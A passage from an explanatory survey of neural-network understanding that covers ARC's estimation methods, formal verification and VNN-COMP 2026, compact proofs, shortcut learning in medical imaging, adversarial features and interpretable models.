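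But the handmade network has 22 hidden units and the trained one has only 16. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the handmade version. Even the descriptions of the five units are approximate, and their errors grow as the units become more complicated. This account does not imply an accuracy of 95.3% rather than 90% or 99%, so it is not yet an explanation by ARC's standard.

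Readers who worked on the problem later described the network more fully. One found that four units closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the pattern of active units is fairly stable after a large input, so the remaining steps can be merged into one linear map. These analyses relied partly on watching the network run, and they did not produce an estimate deduced from the weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still called such networks "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and proposed matching the accuracy of sampling as a more practical goal.

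### Estimating averages without samples

ARC has reached that goal for some much larger networks, but only when their weights are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over Gaussian inputs. Their method tracks how each layer changes the distribution of activations instead of running inputs through the network.

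It summarises a distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian, and for an exact Gaussian they are all zero. Cumulant propagation works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent.
2. At each weight matrix W, multiply the means by W, and replace the covariance matrix C with WCWᵀ. Similar formulas give the higher cumulants.
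3. At each nonlinearity, write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials and keep the terms that matter most. For example, ReLU turns a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 into a variable with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. If two such Gaussians have a small correlation r, their covariance after ReLU is about r/4 + r²/4π.
4. Continue to the output and read off its mean.

For the product network from the first section, the calculation requires only the means. Each of the four hidden units receives a Gaussian with variance 2, so its average activation is 0.40 × √2 = 0.56. The average output is exactly ½(0.56 + 0.56 − 0.56 − 0.56) = 0. With more hidden layers, the method becomes approximate, because later units receive sums of activations that are no longer Gaussian. In a wide random network, these sums are still close to Gaussian because each combines many nearly independent terms.

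Suppose the network has n units per layer and we want a mean squared error of ε². Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs at a cost of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation needs only about n/ε², provided ε² is at most of the order of 1/n². Ignoring constants, that makes it 256 times cheaper at a width of 256. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinearities, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions compared with sampling as follows:

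| Hidden layers | Error compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher once the method includes fourth-order cumulants |

The method is especially good at estimating rare events. With N samples, an event with a probability well below 1/N usually doesn't appear, and guessing zero would be better than sampling. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, Wu and colleagues' method had a typical error under 30% even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. ARC's main reason for the work is that a dangerous failure might be too rare to show up in any practical number of tests. These estimates have no guaranteed error bound, unlike the compact proofs in the next section.

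### Why trained networks are harder

The method relies on units' activations being nearly independent, and training breaks this assumption by coordinating the weights so that units respond to the same patterns. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder that cumulants can handle. They expect that finding the structured part will require a record of the training process.

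Random networks aren't a solved problem either. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* launched a contest to estimate the average output of random networks with eight hidden layers of width 256. The announcement says that ARC's methods break down as depth grows, and that trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August, describes the approach as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation, an idea the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a search like gradient descent could find explanations for what gradient descent has produced. He thinks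 this is less likely than not, and puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. He notes that nobody can yet predict from the weights of a model such as GPT-5.6 how often it will solve randomly generated mathematics problems.

### Objections to a general theory

Many researchers doubt that a general theory of deep learning is possible, or that it would be worth the effort. The simplest argument is that people have looked for one for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, that experiments are now plentiful and easy to run, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. These points make past failure weaker evidence against a theory, but they aren't evidence that one is near.

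Sceptics also point to the gap between the networks in the theory and large language models. Simon and colleagues don't expect to explain a whole language model soon, but they argue that partial theories already help to build them. Their best example is copying settings from small models to large ones. Scaling laws are a weaker example, because engineers measure the exponents instead of deriving them. But the rules for copying settings can largely be worked out from simple linear networks, so their success doesn't show that building large models requires an elaborate theory.

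Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to make the important advances together with AI, and add that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. ARC encourages entrants in its contest to use language models as much as they like, partly to find out how much progress the models can make on a problem with a clear numerical score. But a better score may not bring much understanding, and ARC is unsure whether it will learn anything general from entries written mostly by AI.

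The strongest objection is that a theory of data is missing. Networks with very different designs often perform about equally well on the same data, so the data may be the main reason they succeed. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary, but say that a theory of how networks learn from it is necessary too. The small networks in this section are evidence for this view. Researchers could explain the modular addition networks so well largely because the data for that task have an exact description. Finding the second-largest of ten random numbers has an equally exact description, but the 432 weights that do it are still largely unexplained.

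## What can be proved about a network's behaviour?

Researchers can sometimes prove that a network behaves correctly without knowing anything about its features. Formal verification treats the network as a formula and proves that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. By 2026 it worked on an image classifier with 138 million weights, though only for limited changes to individual photographs. Compact proofs instead use an explanation of how a network works to guarantee its average accuracy. So far they cover whole networks only when the networks are small and solve simple mathematical tasks. Both kinds of proof need a precise definition of correct behaviour, and for many tasks nobody can write one.

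### A specification for the product network

A specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. For the product network from the first section, we could require a positive output whenever x₁ and x₂ are both within 0.4 of 1. This set contains infinitely many points, so testing can't prove that the output is positive for all of them.

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest possible value of every quantity in the network, one layer at a time:

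| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0.8 |
| h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 0.8 |

The output is ½(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), so it is at least ½(1.2 + 0 − 0.8 − 0.8) = −0.2. This bound is too weak to prove the specification, which may still be true. The unit h₃ reaches 0.8 only when x₁ exceeds x₂ by 0.8, and h₄ only when x₂ exceeds x₁ by 0.8, so no input produces both. Intervals don't capture this constraint, and in a deep network the resulting error builds up from layer to layer.

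### Linear bounds and branching

Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. ReLU(z) isn't linear, but for z between −0.8 and 0.8 it never exceeds the line ½z + 0.4. With z = x₁ − x₂, h₃ is at most ½z + 0.4 and h₄ is at most −½z + 0.4. Adding these bounds cancels z, so h₃ + h₄ is at most 0.8. The output is then at least ½(1.2 − 0.8) = 0.2, which proves the specification.

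To find the exact minimum, we can split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₄ is zero, h₃ is x₁ − x₂, and the output is x₂, which is at least 0.6. If x₂ is larger, the output is x₁, which is also at least 0.6. The true minimum is therefore 0.6.

If each input may vary by r instead of 0.4, the methods give the following bounds:

| Method | Lower bound on the output | Proves a positive output for |
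|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 3r | r < 1/3 |
| Linear bounds | 1 − 2r | r < 1/2 |
| Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 1 − r | r < 1 |

Branch and bound automates the splitting. A program computes a bound for the whole input set. If the bound is too weak, the program splits the problem in two, by fixing the sign of one undecided ReLU or halving the range of an input, and repeats the calculation on each part. It drops a part as soon as the bound proves the condition there. Once every ReLU has a definite sign, the network is linear and standard methods find its exact minimum, so for a ReLU network the procedure always finishes if it has enough time. Verifiers also run an attack, which follows the network's gradients to try to find an input that violates the condition.

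### Why the worst case is exponential

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Good bounds usually eliminate most of them, but probably no method can do so every time. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and a method that did so for one could be used to solve all the others that fast too.

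Proving what a ReLU network can output can be hard because the network can encode a logical formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false, and 0 if it is true. If each clause in the formula has such a unit and the output y₁ is 1 minus their sum, then y₁ is 1 exactly when every clause is true. A second output y₂ detects fractional inputs by adding up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x between 0 and 1. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so y₂ is zero only if every variable is 0 or 1. Proving that y₁ never reaches 1 while y₂ is zero means proving that no assignment makes the whole formula true. With three variables per clause, deciding whether such an assignment exists is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

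### VNN-COMP 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current verifiers work in practice. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct verdict, 0 for no verdict and −150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises its expected score only if the guess has a better than 15 in 16 chance of being right. The organisers ran all 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks.

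| Tool | Specifications proved | Counterexamples found | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Two researchers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write Vibecheck over two months. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more complex methods help mostly with proofs.

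The overall percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Nearly a third of them concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and the two leading tools solved all of these. On the other hand, the designers of several image benchmarks removed specifications that a simple method could already prove. Results for single benchmarks are more informative. These are for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
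|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its operations as well as its size. α,β-CROWN easily handled the largest network, VGG-16, on specifications ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but attention multiplies activations together and applies other nonlinear functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The traffic-sign networks round many intermediate values to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any specification for them. Verification methods have also improved. The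 ACAS Xu specifications originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within about two minutes each.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, compared with α,β-CROWN's 123. This result calls for caution because the contest accepts a claim that a specification holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the tasks for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

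Engineers can make networks easier to verify by training them for it, but this lowers their accuracy. One benchmark uses CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. Its standard-width network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, compared with about 91% for an ordinary small ResNet. α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% of the images stay correctly classified when each colour value changes by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For another network, which has to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Across the benchmark's six networks, 5% of 60,000 checks were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

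### Rounding and software errors

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The product network's margin of 0.6 is far larger than such errors, but a specification that holds by a tiny margin might hold on one machine and fail on another.

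The organisers of VNN-COMP rerun every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the network's output misses the condition for a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right. Unlike most of the tools, PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

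Verifiers can also contain bugs. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or invalid answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. To trust a verdict, users currently have to trust the whole program that produced it. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs that a much simpler program could check.

### Who defines a pedestrian?

Most specifications for image networks require the network's answer to stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a certain amount. This is easy to write as a formula because it only compares pixel values with those of a given photograph. A carmaker needs the network to detect every pedestrian, but nobody has a formula for that, just as nobody has one for telling dogs from cats. Labelled photographs provide examples but no definition.

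The problem is much smaller when inputs and outputs have a physical meaning. In ACAS Xu, the five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state when the network must not advise a particular turn. Another benchmark covers networks that plan electricity flow in a power grid. Its specifications limit how far a plan may violate constraints such as line capacity, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69.

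For images and text, researchers often use another model to generate the input set. One benchmark computes how a room looks from a different camera position, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Verifiers solved all of the second benchmark's 72 tasks, but each proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include all realistic slants.

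The sentence classifiers have a similar difficulty. Their designers converted paraphrases of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contains them. The verifier tries to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. It found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 cases. However, a point in the box may not correspond to any actual sentence, and some paraphrases may lie outside the box.

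A specification could refer to a network's own features. If a language model has a feature for dangerous pathogens, the specification could require the model to refuse whenever this feature is active. To prove that the model refuses every dangerous request, someone would also have to show that the feature is active on all of them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which this fails. A request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for pathogens, but after a slight paraphrase the strongest features described workplace culture.

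Ladner and Althoff tested how rewording a sentence affects its 20 strongest features in five small language models. They searched for the single-word synonym swaps that disturbed these features most. With sparse autoencoders, GPT-2 kept roughly 11 of the 20 features and Gemma 2 2B kept 17 or 18, averaged across layers. When another language model rephrased the sentence, GPT-2 kept only about five.

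One study used a verifier to look for features that provably survive synonym swaps. For one layer of GPT-2, it built a continuous set around the activations of sentences with synonyms swapped in. Retraining the autoencoder to reconstruct every point in such sets accurately lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-synonym swaps. The method also treats each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet carry the set of possible sentences through the whole model.

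### Compact proofs

Verifiers of this kind use a network's weights but no explanation of what the weights do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation can make a proof shorter. They used the task Max-of-K, in which a transformer reads K numbers and has to output the largest. For K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, which is few enough to run the network on all of them. The network has one attention head and 8,320 weights. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

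In these networks, the attention head gives each number in the input a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 21 and 20, the head puts about 77% of their combined weight on 21. It then copies what it attends to into the output, and 21 gets the highest score.

Each proof has two parts. A theorem states that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A computer then carries out the calculation for one particular network. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They devised 102 such strategies, which include these:

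| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

(The operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two, which hides the saving in the last row.)

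The second strategy gives a proof about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on the head mixing the input numbers with positive weights. Suppose a wrong answer scores higher than the right one on some input. It still scores higher if we keep the largest number and the last number, and replace all the others with copies of whichever one helps the wrong answer most. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The guarantee drops to 95.3% because when one check fails, the proof counts every input that depends on it as an error.

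A proof that considers only two numbers at a time has to bound different parts of the network separately, which can make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, so the lower bound is −10. If we know the second part depends mainly on y, we can move its average for each y into the first part before taking minimums. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

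Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the network. The accuracy of that understanding also matters. Many of the short proofs assume that the attention scores depend on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

### Errors without structure

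The main obstacle to a proof is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The matrix of attention scores is a product of four weight matrices, each mostly one strong pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. The remainders mostly cancel in the trained network, but a proof can't assume this without justification, so it has to allow for the worst combination.

The worst case can be much larger than the typical case. If we add 1,000 errors of size 0.01 with random signs, the total is typically about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, their upper bound on the error in the attention scores was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. As one option, they suggest giving up the guarantee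 and estimating the typical case, as the mechanistic estimates in the previous section do.

### How far compact proofs have scaled

The Max-of-K transformer has no hidden layer of ReLU units. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a network that has one, with 512 units trained on addition modulo 59. They explain the layer through the equation

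∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(ω(a + b − c))

where the integral covers a full circle. The right-hand side is the score that the Fourier algorithm gives to the answer c. Each unit has its own phase φ and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve.

The height of the curve changes by at most 2 per unit of φ, so the spacing of the rectangles limits the error for every a, b and c at once. Calculating this limit takes time proportional to the number of weights. For the four frequencies in the network, the limit is 48% to 70% of the typical size of the correct integral, while the actual errors are 3% to 5%. The limit is informative because an error of 100% would mean that the explanation captured nothing, but it is more than ten times the actual error.

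Compact proofs can also help to choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports that two earlier studies of networks for group operations, such as modular addition or combining permutations, gave explanations that seemed valid but contradicted each other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more detailed explanation that gives a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations in general, though Jaburi also co-wrote the 2024 study.

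In all of these studies, people had to write the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with a single list of features. The proof follows the gap between the network's real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction from layer to layer:

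new gap ≤ K × old gap + error added in this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference. If K is 3 in each of four layers, an initial gap can grow up to 81-fold. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave an informative limit for a single block of ReLU-like units, but not for the whole model.

Part of the error arises because several features affect the same unit, while the proof includes only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total input to a unit. A penalty during training raised this share to 80%, but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. This should make proofs tighter, but not yet tight enough to cover a whole language model.

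*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines verification with interpretability more directly, using a verifier to find circuits that provably agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models.

### What each proof guarantees

A verifier's proof holds for every input in a given set, but the set is usually small. For example, each photograph needs its own proof that an image classifier is stable around it. Certifying thousands of test images gives a good statistical estimate for similar images, but not a proof. Verifiers can cover every possible situation when there are few input variables. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for control systems with two to six variables, and three tools solved all 12 of its tasks.

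A compact proof covers all inputs at once but allows exceptions. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy on Max-of-K allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 17 million inputs, without identifying them. This is enough if mistakes do little harm, but it can't rule out a rare, disastrous one. Compact proofs also need a specification, because accuracy can only be measured if every input has a correct answer. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but for photographs or text a proof would have to rely on a fixed set of labelled examples, and its guarantee would cover only those.

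## How much trust does a partial description justify?

A partial description of a network can justify trust in particular claims about it, such as its error rate on patients like those it was tested on. It rarely justifies trust in the whole network, because training keeps any feature that predicts the labels, including features that stop working outside the training data. Building models on features that people understand prevents some of these failures, but people can choose bad features too. Regulators ask for evidence about a network's data, testing and supervision, and don't demand a full description of it.

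### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in a dataset but has little to do with the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) traced one in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a convolutional network on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on new images from both and from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

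| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images than on either set alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but 1.2% of the NIH's, so about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without it. Without looking at the lungs, a classifier that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get an AUC of about 0.86.

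Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

To find out whether the pneumonia detector used this information, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The size of that drop is uncertain because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gain at the two hospitals clearly did not carry over.

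Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show the chest tube that treats it. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Later models have had similar problems. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that COVID-19 detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the representations of networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images cluster more strongly by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy from the representations of nine of the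 ten models tested.

However, a network doesn't necessarily rely on everything its activations contain. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test that removed most of the hospital information from one such model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Further training can also help. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised ten models' average score on an index of robustness to such differences from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their performance on other tasks.

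### Predictive features that people can't see

Some features predict the labels well but change completely after alterations too small for a person to notice. An input altered in this way to fool a network is called an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often work by changing features that are useful for prediction.

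"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, where the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is also robust if this average stays positive after an adversary changes every input x, within a fixed limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.

Suppose each of an image's 10,000 pixels is on average 0.02 brighter than a baseline for cats and 0.02 darker for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling them apart, but averaging all the pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01. The sign of the average, measured from the baseline, is then a feature that identifies the animal 97.7% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 in the wrong direction is invisible among the noise, but it makes the same feature wrong 97.7% of the time.

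Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a random class and alter the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Give the altered image the new label. To a person, the result might be an ordinary picture of a dog labelled "ship".
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

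The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new label depended on the true one, so every dog might be labeled a cat. The visible features then pointed consistently to a wrong answer, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images and again found useful but fragile features in all of them. They also tried adversarial training, which discourages fragile features by teaching a network to give the same answer after small worst-case alterations. They tested the resulting networks on normal images and on images with changes such as blur or altered contrast.

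| Images and training | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Fragile features therefore help under familiar conditions and mostly hurt under unfamiliar ones. The gap might be smaller in practice, because the researchers used tiny images with artificial changes and didn't train the ordinary networks on such changes. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that fragile features can also mislead a network on unaltered images.

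Non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit these features from "bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Another possible cause is superposition. If a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, activating each of those others by 0.05 raises the feature's reading by 0.5. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that small networks generally became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, and that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Their evidence for a larger image network was only indirect, because nobody can yet measure or control its superposition directly.

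If a network relies on fragile features that people can't see, an explanation in terms of ears and tails may be easy to follow, but it leaves out part of what the network does.

### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) concludes that people should use models they can read whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life. Such a model might be a short list of rules or a sum of a few meaningful quantities, though what counts as readable depends on the field.

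Much of her argument is about the alternative of keeping an unreadable model and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users don't know which. An explanation that always agreed would make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also match the original's predictions while using different features. For example, it might use race to explain a model that actually uses age and criminal history, because all three are correlated.

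Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested explanations by rebuilding each model's predictions from its explanation alone and measuring how closely they matched the model's own predictions on new data. The best of four common explanation methods varied with how strongly the inputs were related to each other. Some widely used measures of explanation quality gave a deliberately damaged explanation a higher score than the intact one.

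Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information, but three rules about age and past crimes predict this equally well. In a project on failures in New York's power grid, algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

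### Designed features can fail too

COMPAS's inputs are also badly chosen. They leave out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The long questionnaire also makes typing errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers contain at least one error.

Predicting a poor proxy, a quantity that stands in badly for the one people care about, can do more damage. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on a program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs, which were easy to understand but a poor proxy for need, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The program therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised their share of those selected from 17.7%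 to 46.5%.

Readable models can also learn shortcuts. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because doctors gave them more intensive care. A hospital that sent these patients home as low-risk would have put them in danger. Doctors could spot the error because the rule was readable, which supports Rudin's case, but they also had to know why the rule was wrong.

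People don't always notice such errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake.

The accuracy lost by using readable rules varies between tasks, and even between cases within a task. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compared readable rules for allocating donated kidneys with XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. The rules were essentially as accurate as XGBoost on the cases where their predictions were most certain, and most of their extra errors came from less certain cases. The system uses XGBoost for some of the kidneys. When errors are concentrated this way, using readable rules for the clear cases seems better than using one kind of model for every case.

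Readable models can also take more work to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that making one as accurate as a black box requires considerable expertise in the subject, so people have to weigh readability against effort as well as accuracy. But *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that a more accurate model doesn't guarantee better outcomes, because people still have to act on its advice.

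Rudin's case is strongest for tables with a few meaningful columns. For photographs, fixed features can make a model much less accurate, as the ImageNet comparisons showed.

### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck model is meant to combine learned features with readable ones. One network predicts concepts that people have chosen, and a second model makes the final prediction from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, used such a model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from concepts such as bone spurs. A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct it, and the final prediction changes accordingly. On their tasks, these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, but someone has to label the concepts in the training data.

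The concepts can also carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a pneumonia detector can pass only the probability of a cloudy patch in the lung to a flexible second model. It could output 0.90 or 0.10 for NIH images and 0.92 or 0.12 for Mount Sinai images. All four probabilities look plausible, but the second model can identify the hospital from the second decimal place.

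Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021. In one test, the only concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The second model had to decide whether digits other than 4 and 5 were odd or even. Neither concept applies to any of these digits, so the model should have had to guess, but it did clearly better than chance.

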